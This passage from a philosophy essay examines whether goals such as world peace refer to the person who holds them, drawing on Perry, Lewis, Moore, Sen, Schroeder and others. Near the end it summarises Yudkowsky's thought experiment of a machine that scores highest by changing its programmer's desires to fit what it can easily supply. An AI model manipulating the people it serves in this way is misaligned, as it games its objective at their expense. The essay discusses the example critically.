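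A goal can also refer to the present without referring to its holder. While busy with graduate admissions, Lewis wrote that he looked forward to an evening when he would sit by the fire and think "Thank goodness that's over!" He would be pleased that admissions were now behind him, not that they had ended on a certain date, which he had known all along. On the night of an armistice, Anna and Dirk may both be glad in this way that the war is over. If the centre is a person at a time, the goal that the war be over has a different value before and after the armistice, but at any one time it has the same value for everyone.

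### Can people act without thinking "I"?

Some philosophers think that Perry and Lewis made too much of "I". In *The Myth of the Essential Indexical* (1990), Millikan accepts that each of us needs a special way of thinking of ourselves, but denies that it is an indexical. The reference of the word "I" changes with the speaker, so a listener must already know who is speaking to understand it. If a postcard from Barcelona reads "I am leaving for a few days in Rome", the "I" doesn't help anyone find out who sent it. Millikan's thought of herself, by contrast, always refers to Ruth Millikan. She compares it to a name, but one that is connected to her abilities, because she knows how to directly move the person it stands for. She calls it an active self-thought and sees no reason why knowing how to move someone should require an indexical.

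*Putting I-Thoughts to Work*, a paper forthcoming in *The Journal of Philosophy*, defends the indexical against her. People get information about themselves in two ways. Some comes through channels that only concern them, like the sense of where their limbs are, and the rest through channels that may concern anybody, like mirrors and speech. When a teacher shouts "Please, leave the room!", each pupil has to work out whether the teacher means him. The thought "He is talking to me" combines the two kinds of information so that the pupil can use both. According to the paper, the best explanation of why this works is the indexical rule that a thought of "I" stands for whoever is thinking it. A rule that pairs a name with a person doesn't depend on who is thinking. The paper allows that people might need an inner name as well.

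Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever go further than Millikan, arguing in *The Inessential Indexical* (2013) that indexicals have no distinctive connection with action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scepticism About Essential Indexicality & Agency* describes their main example, a man called François who ducks to avoid a bullet. They explain his ducking without any "I" by saying that he believes François is about to be shot, wants François not to be shot, and believes François won't be shot if François ducks.

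José Luis Bermúdez objects that François could have all three attitudes and still not duck, because he doesn't believe that he is François. But this objection may not work if François thinks of himself with one of Millikan's active names, since he could then hardly doubt that the name was his. Ofra Magidor adds that many things, such as paralysis, can prevent an action, and nobody would call an explanation of François's ducking incomplete for leaving out the belief that he wasn't paralysed.

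Dilip Ninan and Stephan Torre raise a different problem. A bystander, Anais, may share all of François's beliefs about François and his desire that François not be shot, yet she runs for help instead of ducking. Cappelen and Dever answer that François's ducking is an act open to him but not to her. Torre replies that this isn't enough. If Anais had a magical power to make François duck but didn't know about it, she still wouldn't use it. So it seems that François must also believe that the act is one of *his*, and that belief has an "I" in it.

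This is a good reply, but it concerns what François believes about his options and doesn't show that he needs an "I" in what he wants. Anais wants François not to be shot, and nobody in the debate has trouble understanding her desire.

*Islands of Perspectival Thought* (Morgan 2023) describes Magidor's own example, which is closer to Anna's case. Magidor intends that Oxfam receive a donation, and she reaches into her pocket for a banknote. She forms no separate intention about reaching, just as people form no intentions about their shoulder blades when they reach for something. Her body selects the means without her having to think about it. If this is possible, she acts on an intention that doesn't refer to her. Other philosophers, including Matthew Babb, hold that practical reasoning is always about what one will do oneself. On their view, her real intention is to *bring it about* that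 Oxfam receives a donation.

Morgan agrees with Magidor that action does not require thoughts about "I", but he thinks it does require thoughts about "now". He attributes the difference to the first kind of thought being about an agent and the second being about a moment. One way to see this is that Magidor's hand is always there to carry out her intention, whether or not she thinks about her hand, but the intention that Oxfam receive a donation doesn't determine whether she should reach for her pocket now or next year.

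Perry (2022) thinks that many of his critics misread him. In *Are There Essential Indexicals?*, he says that he was making a point about what people convey with indexicals, and never claimed that an inner word "I" or "now" lies behind every action. A man who sees a waiter set a full mug in front of him learns something about himself, and he can reach for the beer without any inner word for himself.

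The two sides disagree about whether Anna has to think of herself in order to phone the minister, but neither has an argument that her desire for the war to end must refer to her, so the outcome of their dispute matters little to her case.

### If other worlds are as real as this one

So far it hasn't mattered what possible worlds are. They might be abstract descriptions of how things could be, only one of which is true. Lewis, however, believed that our entire cosmos is one of a vast number of worlds, with no connections in space, time or causation between them, as Bricker (2014) explains in *Lewis's On the Plurality of Worlds*. He also believed that whatever might have happened here does happen in some of these worlds. In some, donkeys talk, and those donkeys are as real as ours. Lewis called this view modal realism.

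Lewis, a modal realist, held that nothing is special about the actual world except that we are in it. He treated "actual" as an indexical like "here", so the inhabitants of every other world are also right to call their own world actual. As evidence, he pointed out that nobody can sensibly wonder whether he is actual, just as nobody can sensibly wonder whether he is here.

If Lewis is right, there is peace in countless worlds and war in countless others, so Anna can't hope to achieve peace in all of them. She wants peace in *this* world, and it is this world only because she is in it. Her goal then looks much like Beatriz's, except that it concerns a world instead of a country. People in different worlds who held this goal would each want peace in their own world, so by Parfit's test it gives them different aims. The constancy test gives the same result if we count the whole collection of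 worlds as a single outcome, because that outcome would have a value of 1 for people in peaceful worlds and 0 for everyone else. Within any one world, though, everyone who holds the goal has the same aim.

Robert Merrihew Adams saw a moral problem here before Lewis published his account of desire. In *Theories of Actuality* (1974), he objects that we don't think Henry Kissinger and the Wizard of Oz differ only in how they are related to us. Our moral judgments reflect this. We may be moved by a fictional character's sorrows, but we don't believe it is really bad for evils to occur in a world that isn't actual. We do think it very wrong to make them actual. Adams asks what could be wrong with making evils actual on Lewis's view, when the same evils will occur in another world if they don't occur in ours. If Anna persuades a general not to shell a town, someone just like him still shells a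 town just like it in another world, so it seems she might as well not have tried.

Adams also thinks that Lewis's view makes nonsense of predictions. Suppose that Anna writes "There will actually be peace by 2100". It is natural to think that this same act of writing could have either future, and so occurs in some worlds with peace by 2100 and in others without. "This world" would then fail to pick out any one of them, and Anna would have no reason to predict what is true in one rather than another. Lewis avoids this by denying that anyone exists in more than one world. Other worlds contain only Anna's counterparts, who closely resemble her. But then her hope for peace becomes a hope about which of many similar women she is. Lewis described the crusader this way, and he acknowledged that he owed the comparison with the snob to the pages where Adams accuses him of leading people to indifference.

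Lewis answered the accusation in "A Road to Indifference?", a section of *On the Plurality of Worlds* (1986). According to a post on the website ePhilosopher, he argued that our moral concerns are mostly egocentric. People want to be a cause of good and not of evil, and they neither do nor should concern themselves with the moral character of other worlds. Anna can't cause anything in another world, so on this account she should be concerned about the shelling here but not the shelling there.

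The post argues that this answer conflicts with Lewis's account of causes. For Lewis, Anna's plea caused the general to hold his fire only if he would have fired without it, and that depends on what happens in the most similar worlds where she doesn't plead. So other worlds seem to matter to Anna, but they matter only in the way evidence does. She can rely on them without caring what happens in them, just as a sailor can steer by the stars without caring what becomes of them.

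A greater difficulty is that the reply, as the post reports it, describes Clara better than Anna. Clara wants to be a cause of peace. Anna is content if somebody else causes it, and she stepped aside for a better mediator, so a wish to be the cause of good can't explain why she cares about this world in particular. A modal realist could say instead that Anna cares about everyone who shares a world with her, whether or not she is the one helping them. That would answer Adams without giving her Clara's motive. It would also concede that Anna's goal refers to her, because the goal singles out the people she cares about by their relation to her.

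Anna could instead want peace for people in all worlds. This goal would be agent-neutral but useless, because the collection of worlds couldn't have been different, so nothing she did would add a peaceful world to it. So if Lewis is right about worlds, a goal of peace that can guide Anna's actions has to be relative to her world.

Most people would sooner give up modal realism than accept this about Anna, and they can do so and keep Lewis's account of desire. Lewis noted that Adams, Quine and Robert Stalnaker all treat possible worlds as abstract, and he conceded that most analyses in terms of possible worlds work equally well whether the worlds are abstract or concrete. He thought their view ultimately fails because it seems to make it a necessary truth which world is actual. But if it can be made to work, there is only one real world, so "this world" means everything there is, and no war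 is going on outside it.

In ordinary speech, "world peace" means peace on Earth. Suppose astronomers detect a war on another planet, so far away that nobody here could ever affect it. If Anna is sorry to hear of it, her concern was never limited to her own planet or to what she might cause. If she doesn't care because it isn't our planet, she is more like Beatriz than she seemed.

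## Is anything good without being good relative to someone?

If Anna is sorry about a war on a distant planet, she probably thinks it would be better if that planet were at peace. A sceptic may ask whom it would be better for. If nothing is good except relative to someone, perhaps Anna is only promoting what is good relative to Anna, just as Beatriz promotes what is good relative to Beatriz. G. E. Moore held that goodness is never relative to anyone, and he thought this was enough to refute egoism.

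### Moore on "my own good"

In *Hedonism*, the third chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903), Moore asks what an egoist can mean by "my own good". He argues that the goodness of a pleasure can't belong to the egoist, even if the pleasure does. So the egoist must mean either that the thing he has is good or that his having it is good. In both cases, Moore says, it is good "absolutely", not in some private sense. But if it is good absolutely that the egoist should have the pleasure, everyone else has as much reason as he does to aim at his having it.

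Moore concludes that egoism contradicts itself. Egoists hold that each person ought ultimately to aim only at their own happiness. If people ought to aim only at what is good absolutely, then each person's happiness must be the only good thing there is, which can't be true of more than one person's happiness.

Moore was arguing against Henry Sidgwick, who thought an egoist could avoid the contradiction by saying only that his happiness is the ultimate end *for himself*. Moore replies that this could mean any of four things, none of which helps:

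- The happiness will belong only to him. Then he has reason to aim at it only if it is good absolutely that he should have it.
- It is the only thing he ought to aim at. Then that must be the most he can do for the good of the universe, and egoism is merely advice about means.
- He desires it or thinks it good. Then he is either mistaken or right that it is good absolutely.
- It is fitting that he should aim at what will be his. Then this fitting arrangement is itself good absolutely.

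Sidgwick called the conflict between one's own happiness and everyone's the most profound problem of ethics, and he thought God could remove it by rewarding duty. Moore replied that even God could not make a contradiction true. He thought the only real question was how to choose between one's own good and other people's, and that the same principle applies as when choosing between the good of two strangers.

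If this argument works, it applies to Beatriz as much as to the egoist. If peace in Colombia is good, it is good absolutely, and a Sudanese person who could help bring it about has as much reason to do so as she does.

### Why egoism is not a contradiction

Broad's answer, which Hammerton quotes in part, was that egoism contradicts neutralism but not itself. An egoist says that each person has a different ultimate end, not that many different things are each the sole good. The egoist's claim is no more contradictory than saying that every player in a tournament should try to win it.

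According to Hurka's *Moore in the Middle* (2003), Moore found this hard to accept because he believed that goodness is a simple property that nobody can analyse in other terms. Hurka compares it to squareness. A table may look square from one side of the room and not from the other, but it either is square or isn't. If goodness is like that, nothing can be good from Beatriz's point of view and not from a Sudanese colleague's. Sidgwick, however, defined the good as what one ought to desire, and it may well be that different people ought to desire different things. On this definition, the neutral good is what everyone ought to desire. Hurka thinks this is all Sidgwick meant by his much-mocked phrase "the point of view of the Universe".

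W. D. Ross, who largely shared Moore's view of goodness, eventually accepted both agent-neutral and agent-relative goodness. He thought that virtue and knowledge are good in the main sense, and that everyone has a duty to promote them in everyone. In a secondary sense, he thought, something is good if it is right to take satisfaction in it. Other people's pleasure is good in this sense but one's own isn't, so what is good in this sense varies from person to person.

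Michael Smith (2003), in *Neutral and Relative Value after Moore*, also denies that relative goodness is absurd. If goodness were a relation between an outcome and a person, the egoist would only be saying that happiness is a relative value. Smith favours an account on which judging one outcome better than another means judging that one would prefer it if one's preferences were fully informed, coherent and unified. Every judgment of value then involves a person, the one whose improved preferences count.

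Even if value is always relative to someone, it doesn't follow that people should rank outcomes differently, as Hammerton (2020) points out in *Relativized Rankings*. Perhaps all possible people would have the same preferences if their preferences were fully informed and coherent. Hammerton calls value relative in a *weak* sense if rankings of outcomes belong to people, and relative in a *strong* sense if the correct rankings also differ between people. Only strong relativity gives people different aims. If peace is better than war relative to Anna, Dirk and everyone else, its value is always relative to someone, but they all have reason to want the same outcome.

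Moore's argument therefore fails unless one already accepts his view that goodness is unanalysable. Hurka adds that recognising only agent-neutral goodness leads to a strange account of love. Moore thought that loving someone consists mainly in admiring her good qualities, which seems to imply that one should transfer one's affection to a stranger who has the same qualities to a higher degree. On Hurka's own account, a friend's pleasure and knowledge have more value from one's own point of view than a stranger's.

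### Good burglars and good worlds

Other philosophers doubt, on grammatical grounds, that anything is simply good. Peter Geach argued in *Good and Evil* (1956) that "good" works like "big" rather than "red". A red car is both red and a car, but a big flea is big only for a flea. Similarly, a good burglar is good only as a burglar. We need a noun such as "burglar" or "knife" to know which standard applies, and Geach thought that nouns like "thing" and "event" are too empty to supply one. Judith Jarvis Thomson later extended the argument, claiming that things can be good at chess, good for plants or good to eat, but that nothing is just good. She therefore thought it made no sense to ask which of two worlds is simply better.

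In *Against Agent-Neutral Value* (1989), Eric Mack denies that outcomes have a value that gives everyone reason to promote them, and holds that whatever is valuable is valuable relative to particular people. This view suits his libertarian politics, because without agent-neutral value there is no total good for which a government could sacrifice anyone.

Geach's and Thomson's arguments give Mack little support. If "good" is incomplete without a noun or a respect in which something is good, so is "good relative to Beatriz". And someone who accepts Thomson's view can still say that peace is good for the people it saves from shelling, which doesn't mention Anna unless she is one of them. Hurka (2021) reverses the grammatical argument in *Against 'Good For'/'Well-Being', for 'Simply Good'*. He holds that "good for" has no useful evaluative meaning of its own, so it must either describe some natural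 fact or reduce to "simply good". On his view, "peace is good for the villagers" either describes their condition or means that their lives will contain something simply good.

Anna's goal doesn't depend on which side of this argument is right, since, like Williams's madman, she can want something without thinking it good. She can want a complete outcome whether or not the word "good" can apply to one. Mack's view would instead cast doubt on any belief she has that other people *ought* to share her goal.

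### Ranking outcomes from where one stands

Consequentialism is the view that people should always do whatever leads to the best outcome. Until the 1980s, consequentialists mostly assumed that everyone should use the same ranking of outcomes from better to worse. Hammerton credits the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen with proposing the first version without this assumption, in *Rights and Agency* (1982). In an evaluator-relative ranking, an outcome's place may depend on the evaluator's connection to it.

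Sen used the example of Othello, who is Desdemona's husband and killer, and asked why her death should have the same moral value from his position as from that of someone uninvolved. In Hammerton's example, the person ranking the outcomes does not act. If either a man's mother or an equally worthy stranger will drown, he should presumably rank his mother's drowning as worse, while someone who knows neither should rank the two deaths as equally bad.

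Ranking outcomes relative to Beatriz is different from ranking them by how good they are *for* her. Dying for Colombia would be bad for her, but it may be better relative to her than surviving while her country burns. This relativity to the agent also differs from appraiser relativism, because Beatriz's ranking may be correct relative to her no matter who is talking about it.

Donald Regan replied to Sen in *Against Evaluator Relativity* (1983). Regan is sympathetic to Moore, and complains in *How to Be a Moorean* (2003) that Moore's doctrines are more often ridiculed than defended. Hammerton counts Regan among the critics who think the ordinary idea of moral goodness leaves no room for relative values. Broome has a similar doubt. When someone says that breaking a promise would be worse for the person who made it, Broome can understand this as a claim about her interests. But the theory needs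 it to mean that the *general* good is worse from her position, and he isn't sure it can mean that.

Another worry is that agent-relative value brings people into conflict. Suppose a neighbour can save either his own child or Beatriz's. Relative to Beatriz, it is better if he saves hers, so it seems she should trick him into doing so. Hammerton answers that her ranking can take the trick into account. If deceiving a father into abandoning his child is worse relative to Beatriz than losing her own, she will not trick him. Sen seems to have said something similar in reply to Regan. Philip Pettit complains that people with such rankings no longer recognise a common good, only a common structure in their separate goods. He is right, but the same is true of Broad's Englishman and German, who accept each other's obligations without sharing an aim, and Broad did not find their attitude incoherent.

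### One killing or five

Relative rankings interest moral philosophers mainly because they let a consequentialist accept prohibitions like Emil's. Consequentializing a moral theory means restating it as a requirement to bring about the best outcome, with outcomes ranked so that the same acts count as right or wrong as in the original theory.

Suppose five men are each about to kill somebody, and Emil can stop them all only by killing an innocent bystander. Most people who accept a prohibition on killing think he must not kill the bystander. Emil ranks outcomes by counting a killing by himself as −10 and a killing by anyone else as −1. Ben, who is watching and can do nothing, also ranks outcomes relative to himself, so a killing by Ben would count as −10 and any other as −1.

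| What happens | Relative to Emil | Relative to Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Emil kills one person and the five men kill nobody | −10 | −1 |
| Emil refrains and the five men kill five people | −5 | −5 |

Emil refrains from killing because −5 is better than −10 on his ranking. Ben would prefer him to kill because −1 is better than −5 on Ben's. Both men can still accept the same moral theory because, as Hammerton explains, an act is right or wrong according to the ranking of the person who performs it. Ben can therefore think that Emil did the right thing and still wish that he had done otherwise.

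With these numbers, Emil may kill to stop ten killings and must kill to stop eleven. An absolute prohibition would have to rank one killing by Emil as worse than *any* number of killings by other people, and no fixed pair of finite numbers can produce that ranking.

A single ranking for everyone could not yield the same verdicts. Schroeder shows this with Franz, Hans and Jens from Howard's example, none of whom may murder to stop the other two from murdering. Let *F*, *H* and *J* be the badness of a murder by Franz, Hans and Jens respectively. Franz's prohibition requires *F* to be greater than *H* + *J*, and Hans's requires *H* to be greater than *F* + *J*. Adding these inequalities gives 2*J* < 0, which would make a murder by Jens a good thing. The contradiction disappears if the two inequalities belong to different rankings.

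### Killings that one would commit oneself

Now suppose that Emil himself would commit all five later killings. He is losing his mind, and he correctly foresees that he will kill five people next Friday unless he kills one person now. Killing now would prevent the later killings, perhaps because the police would lock him up. Hammerton calls a case like this *Raskolnikov*, after the murderer in Dostoevsky's *Crime and Punishment*. If each of Emil's own killings counts as −10 no matter when it happens, killing now totals −10 and refraining totals −50, so Emil should kill the one person.

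Some philosophers, including Portmore, accept this verdict. They think that if Emil will break the rule whatever he does, he should break it as little as possible. Others, including Frances Kamm, think he still must not kill the bystander. If saving five people from someone else doesn't justify killing a bystander, it is hard to see why saving five people from Emil should. Making an exception for his own later killings seems to show more concern for his record than for the bystander.

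To get the second verdict, a consequentialist has to relativize the ranking to times as well as people. A killing by Emil at the moment of choice counts as −10, and every other killing counts as −1, including his own at other times:

| Emil's choice today | All his killings count −10 | Only his killings today count −10 |
|---|---|---|
| Kill one person now | −10 | −10 |
| Refrain, and kill five people on Friday | −50 | −5 |

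Emil refrains under the time-relative ranking, but the ranking changes on Friday. The five killings then count as −50, while a killing earlier in the week would count as only −1, so Emil will correctly wish he had killed the bystander. His Friday self has the same relation to him here that Ben had in the earlier case.

Broome shows that a rule can be relative to times without being relative to people. A rule might require everybody to spend all available resources on miners who are trapped *now*, even if that leaves too little to rescue a larger number trapped later. This rule gives everyone the same aim at any one time, but the aim changes. Parfit thought that a theory should be relative to both people and times or to neither, because "I" and "now" play similar roles in the question "What should I do now?" Hammerton finds the analogy unconvincing, since there may be independent reasons for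 treating people one way and times another.

James Dreier has even proposed rankings relative to possible worlds. Suppose a couple could have many children who would live very well but leave their parents slightly worse off. If the couple has the children, the children's happiness counts, so having them was better. If the couple doesn't, no children exist whose happiness could count, so not having them was better. Each world is therefore best by its own ranking. As Hammerton notes, this can't help the couple decide, since their decision determines which ranking applies, though it might explain why they could be content either way.

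### Is every moral theory about the best outcome?

Dreier suggested in 1993 that every moral theory is consequentialist, because even someone who obeys strict prohibitions is "out to maximize the good" as she understands it. On this view, Emil and a utilitarian disagree about how to rank outcomes, and about whether everyone should use the same ranking, but each tries to bring about the outcome they rank highest.

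Campbell Brown set limits to this in *Consequentialize This* (2011). He argued that consequentialism would have no content if every theory counted as consequentialist. He held that a consequentialist theory must be agent-neutral, allow no moral dilemmas, and satisfy a condition he calls dominance, which keeps its verdicts in different situations consistent with a single ranking.

The ban on dilemmas rules out a theory that says a mediator who has made two incompatible promises does wrong whichever she breaks. Any ranking of her two options has at least one at the top, so no ranking can make both wrong. The consistency condition would exclude a theory that requires choosing A over B, B over C, and C over A, because no ranking can be circular.

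Someone who accepts evaluator-relative rankings will drop Brown's first condition. The other two still matter, though determined relativizers can get around them. In an earlier manuscript, Brown himself discussed rankings relative to an agent, a set of alternatives and a world. If the ranking may change with the available alternatives, the circular preferences above are easy to represent, because each pair of options has its own ranking. But a ranking made anew for each choice explains nothing, since one must already know what is right in order to construct the ranking.

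The same caution applies to people's goals. Emil's refusal to fight fits a ranking in which his own fighting is very bad, but that doesn't show he is trying to maximize anything, since he may never have compared outcomes.

### What does "good-relative-to" mean?

Schroeder accepts that relative rankings can reproduce prohibitions, but objects in *Teleology, Agent-Relative Value, and 'Good'* (2007) that nobody has explained what the rankings measure. He invents a theory called agent-relative orangeology, on which each person should bring about the most of what is orange-relative-to her. Given suitable assumptions about what is orange relative to whom, it forbids exactly the same killings as the theory that uses "good-relative-to". If "good-relative-to" is only a theoretical term like "electron", then the two theories are the same, and the word "good" merely makes one of them sound better.

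Schroeder looks for an ordinary expression that could give "good relative to" a meaning. "Good for" fails because people often have to keep promises at their own expense, and because rain is good for trees, which have no obligations. "Good from Emil's point of view" also fails if it means that things look good to Emil. A killing by Emil would have to look worse to him than five killings by others, and each of the other killers would likewise have to see his own killing as the worst. They can't all be right, so the prohibition on killing would depend on people being wrong about value.

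Some defenders reply that philosophers already have an uncontroversial distinction between relative and neutral value, which they owe to Nagel. Schroeder denies this, arguing that Nagel distinguished two kinds of *reasons*, assumed that every reason is a reason to promote some state of affairs, and then began writing about relative and neutral *values* without separately distinguishing them.

Schroeder also questions the main attraction of consequentialism, the idea that it can never be wrong to bring about the best available outcome. Dreier and Portmore claim that relative rankings preserve this idea, since Emil brings about what is best relative to him. But prohibitions seemed paradoxical because they forbid what would be best in the ordinary sense, and giving "best" a new sense doesn't change that. Schroeder says an atheist could likewise accept the sentence "God exists" if "God" were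 the name of his wristwatch. *Not So Promising After All* (2006) argues that even if the ordinary word "good" were evaluator-relative, the idea would be true only if our intuitions about prohibitions were false.

One reply is that people already talk this way. Hammerton imagines a flood in which a parent rescues two strangers' children and lets her own drown. Someone might say that her own child's drowning was the worse outcome from her position as a parent. This would be a moral criticism, not a remark about her interests. In *Neutral and Relative Value*, Cullity (2015) imagines that his daughter and another person's son compete for a job and his daughter gets it. The two parents would naturally describe that result differently, even if they agree about who was the better candidate.

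Portmore's reply is more systematic. He explains value in terms of fitting attitudes, so an outcome is good relative to Emil if it is fitting for Emil to desire it. Many philosophers accept this kind of analysis for other reasons, and it seems obvious that what it is fitting for someone to desire can depend on who they are. It may be fitting for a mother to prefer that her own child get a treat, while a bystander has no reason to care which child gets it.

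Schroeder had anticipated this. He says that on the fitting-attitude analysis, an outcome can be neutrally good only by being good relative to everyone. But a defender of prohibitions wants to say that Emil's killing the bystander would be neutrally better and still worse relative to Emil. On this analysis, the killing would then be both better and worse relative to Emil, since he is included in "everyone".

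Jussi Suikkanen avoids the contradiction by defining neutral goodness as what it would be fitting for an impartial spectator to desire. Ben's column in the table can serve as the spectator's, as long as Ben isn't one of the people involved. Smith instead distinguishes between the features that make an outcome good. When a falling tree narrowly misses a child, everyone can be glad that a child is safe, and the child's father can also be glad that *his* child is safe. Similarly, everyone, including Emil, can count five deaths against his refraining, but only Emil can count in its favour that *he* hasn't killed.

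These replies seem to meet the charge that "good-relative-to" is meaningless, but they do less to preserve the idea that one may always bring about the best outcome. If "best relative to Emil" means "what it is fitting for Emil to prefer", the idea becomes that Emil may always do what it is fitting for him to prefer. Someone who had never been tempted by consequentialism could accept that. The problem hardly arises for goals, because there the ranking measures how much someone wants each outcome. We can say that Emil's desire not to kill is stronger than his desire that five other killings not happen, without calling anything good.

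### Special reasons from a shared ranking

Relative values might be unnecessary if people could get special reasons from values that are the same for everybody. Tom Dougherty suggested in 2013 that killing someone *in order to prevent other killings* is a different kind of act from killing out of revenge, and that everyone could share the aim of minimizing the first kind before the second. Suppose a preventive killing counts as −10 and a vengeful one as −1, whoever commits it. If the five men are out for revenge, the total is −10 if Emil kills the bystander and −5 if he refrains, and these figures are the same for Ben as for Emil.

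Hammerton answers that this gives the wrong result in other cases. Suppose Emil can make sure either that he doesn't kill someone in revenge or that Ben doesn't. The shared ranking makes these equally important, but under a prohibition on killing, Emil should give priority to not killing anyone himself. The arithmetic also fails if the five men are themselves about to commit preventive killings. Their killings would then total −50, and Emil would have to kill the bystander to stop them.

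Ridge's suggestion about expected happiness has a more modest result. Two people with different expectations may have reason to do different things, but they would still want the same outcome, like two doctors who prescribe different drugs because they have read different test results.

Jörg Löschke goes further, proposing that a reason's strength can depend on the agent's perspective on a value. The treaty would end four wars elsewhere but prolong the one in Colombia. If ending each war would be equally good, Anna's reasons for the treaty are four times as strong as her reasons against it. But if Beatriz's connection to Colombia makes her reason to end that war five times as strong as her reason to end any other, she should oppose the treaty, even though she agrees with Anna about how good each peace would be.

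## If values come from a person's attitudes, are they about that person?

Many philosophers believe that nothing would be good if nobody cared about anything. On their view, peace is good because people value it, or would value it if they thought about it carefully enough. Suppose Anna agrees and thinks peace matters because she values it. A critic can then say that her real goal is for the things she values to come about, and that peace just happens to be one of them.

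### Where a value comes from and what it is about

In *Dispositional Theories of Value* (1989), David Lewis proposed that something is a value if and only if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions. He offered this as a schema, since it leaves open what valuing is, which kinds of thing can be values, what conditions are ideal and who "we" are. At the same symposium, Michael Smith (1989) defended a similar theory of moral rightness. He did not see the two theories as competitors, because he thought a theory of rightness could be based partly on a theory of value.

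If "we" is reduced to one person, the result is idealizing subjectivism. On this view, peace is valuable relative to Anna if, and because, she would value it after ideal reflection. Ideal reflection usually includes knowing the relevant facts, imagining them vividly and resolving contradictions in what one wants. Anna can therefore be wrong about what is valuable relative to her. She may support a treaty without knowing that a secret clause lets one army rearm, or she may have taken up disarmament only to impress a friend and would drop it if she realised this. The word "because" distinguishes subjectivism from the view that peace is good whatever anybody feels. Someone who holds that view might also expect Anna to value peace after ideal reflection, but only because she would then see that it was good.

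The critic has confused what makes peace valuable with what Anna is trying to achieve. A speed limit exists because a parliament voted for it, but a driver who obeys it is controlling her car's speed and may never think about parliament.

In Nagel's form, Anna's principle gives everyone reason to promote whatever would bring the world nearer to peace. The critic replaces this agent-neutral principle with an agent-relative one: for every x and every A, x has reason to promote A if A would bring about what x would value after ideal reflection. A subjectivist can accept the principle about peace as basic to her ethics and explain its authority by saying that everyone would value peace after ideal reflection. As Ridge points out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, theories that base reasons on informed desires therefore leave open whether reasons are agent-relative.

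This reply is weaker if some people would not value peace even after ideal reflection. Egan (2012), in *Relativist Dispositional Theories of Value*, describes such failures to converge as a recurring problem for theories like Lewis's. If a general would still love war after such reflection, a subjectivist can hardly say that everyone has reason to promote peace. She may have to make the principle about reflection her basic one, and her theory of reasons would then be agent-relative. But Anna's *goal* would still be neutral, because its bracketed content is "every country is at peace", whether or not the general has any reason to want peace.

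### A pill that makes war acceptable

The critic can reply that what is in the brackets assumes the point in dispute, and that they should contain "x gets what x values" instead. We can test which version is right by asking what Anna would do if she could change her values.

In *The Meaning of Right* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence, imagines a pill that would make him want to kill people. Suppose somebody offers Anna a milder pill that would make her content with war and leave her caring only about her garden, which is doing well. The war has a 10 per cent chance of ending if she refuses the pill and keeps working, and a 5 per cent chance if she takes it and stops.

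| Anna's choice | Chance of peace | Chance that she gets what she then values |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse the pill | 10% | 10% |
| Take the pill | 5% | nearly 100% |

Anna refuses the pill if she wants peace. But if her goal is that whatever she values comes about, she may well accept it, since the pill makes her almost certain to achieve that goal.

Williams's manipulator offered Anna a false belief that the war would end, which would appeal to a psychological egoist who wants to feel satisfied. If she took the pill instead, Anna would know that the war was still going on, and she would really have what she valued. Somebody might insist on actually getting what she wants but not mind what it is. The pill can reveal this self-referential goal, which the manipulator's offer would not reveal.

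A refusal isn't conclusive, because Anna might only be afraid of becoming a different person. To rule this out, we can suppose that if she refuses the first pill, she must take a second one that would change her just as much. It would leave her devoted to peace but make her lose all interest in her garden, her friends and her favourite music. If she would rather take the second pill, fear of change can't be what makes her refuse the first.

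Yudkowsky's *Morality as Fixed Computation* (2008) describes what could happen if somebody gave a machine the critic's version of the goal. A programmer tells the machine to do what he wants. The machine assigns a value of 20 to a world where he weakly wants X and gets twenty units of it, and 60 to a world where he strongly wants Y and gets thirty units. If he wants one and gets the other, the value is 0. Suppose he weakly wants X, which is hard to get, while Y is as common as iron atoms. The machine will score highest by making him strongly want Y and then supplying it. Yudkowsky argues that forbidding the machine to change him doesn't help much, because even talking to people changes them.

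Yudkowsky thinks people plainly don't judge futures this way, or they would ask to be changed to want something easy to get. One reader replied that he wouldn't mind being blissed out by iron atoms. Another pointed out that people study ascetic philosophies to make their desires easier to satisfy, and asked whether anyone would turn down a pill that made vegetable juice taste like a milkshake.

Anna would probably take the juice pill. When she orders a milkshake, she wants to enjoy her drink, and she will enjoy the juice just as much once the pill has changed her tastes. The content of that goal is [x enjoys what x drinks], which refers to her. So some goals refer to the person who holds them and others don't, and we can't tell which kind a goal is just from the fact that it comes from that person's attitudes.

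### Fixing the reference to present attitudes

The pill seems to pose a problem for subjectivists. If peace is valuable relative to Anna only because she values it, it will stop being valuable relative to her once she has taken the pill. She might therefore conclude that the pill would do no harm, since by the time the war got worse, it would not be bad relative to her.

One way to avoid this is to assess every outcome by the attitudes she has *now*. Let S(w, a) be how well a world w satisfies a set of attitudes a. We can then write two different rankings of worlds:

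- S(w, a_w), where a_w stands for the attitudes Anna has in world w
- S(w, a_0), where a_0 stands for the attitudes she has at present, improved by ideal reflection

The pill changes Anna's attitudes in a world with war, so that world ranks higher on the a_w ranking. It can't raise that world on the a_0 ranking, because taking the pill doesn't change a_0. A reader of Yudkowsky's post suggested a similar remedy for the machine, which was to define human values by what was true before it started running.

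Philosophers call this fixing the reference of a word. Suppose a painter points at the sky at noon and calls its colour "noon blue". When the sky turns red that evening, "noon blue" still refers to the same blue, because the painter used the sky only to pick out the colour. Similarly, Anna's present attitudes may settle what she means by "valuable", and she can then use the word to talk about worlds where she has other attitudes. A term that refers to the same thing in every possible situation is a *rigid designator*.

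However, fixing the reference doesn't remove Anna from her goal. "That whatever I value at present comes about" still refers to her, and if Dirk had a goal with the same wording, he would have a different aim. To see whether Anna has this goal or simply wants peace, we can suppose she learns from a friend that she cares much less about peace than she had thought, and much more about quiet. If she wants whatever she now values, she should welcome the correction and start working for quiet. If she wants peace, she will more likely be dismayed, and may look for ways to keep her interest in it from fading.

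The device also makes some disagreements hard to describe. If Anna's attitudes settle what she means by "valuable", and the general's attitudes settle what he means by it, then her claim that "peace is valuable" and his reply "no, it isn't" may both be true. This comes close to appraiser relativism, although here the two speakers mean different things by the same word. Anna would have the same trouble disagreeing with her past self. Suppose that at eighteen she thought war was glorious, and no amount of reflection would have changed her mind then. At sixty she can say that war was never glorious, even when she was eighteen. But she can't say that her claim at eighteen was false, because her words then referred to what she valued at that age. Most people who have changed their minds about something important want to say that they used to be wrong.

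### Yudkowsky's fixed question

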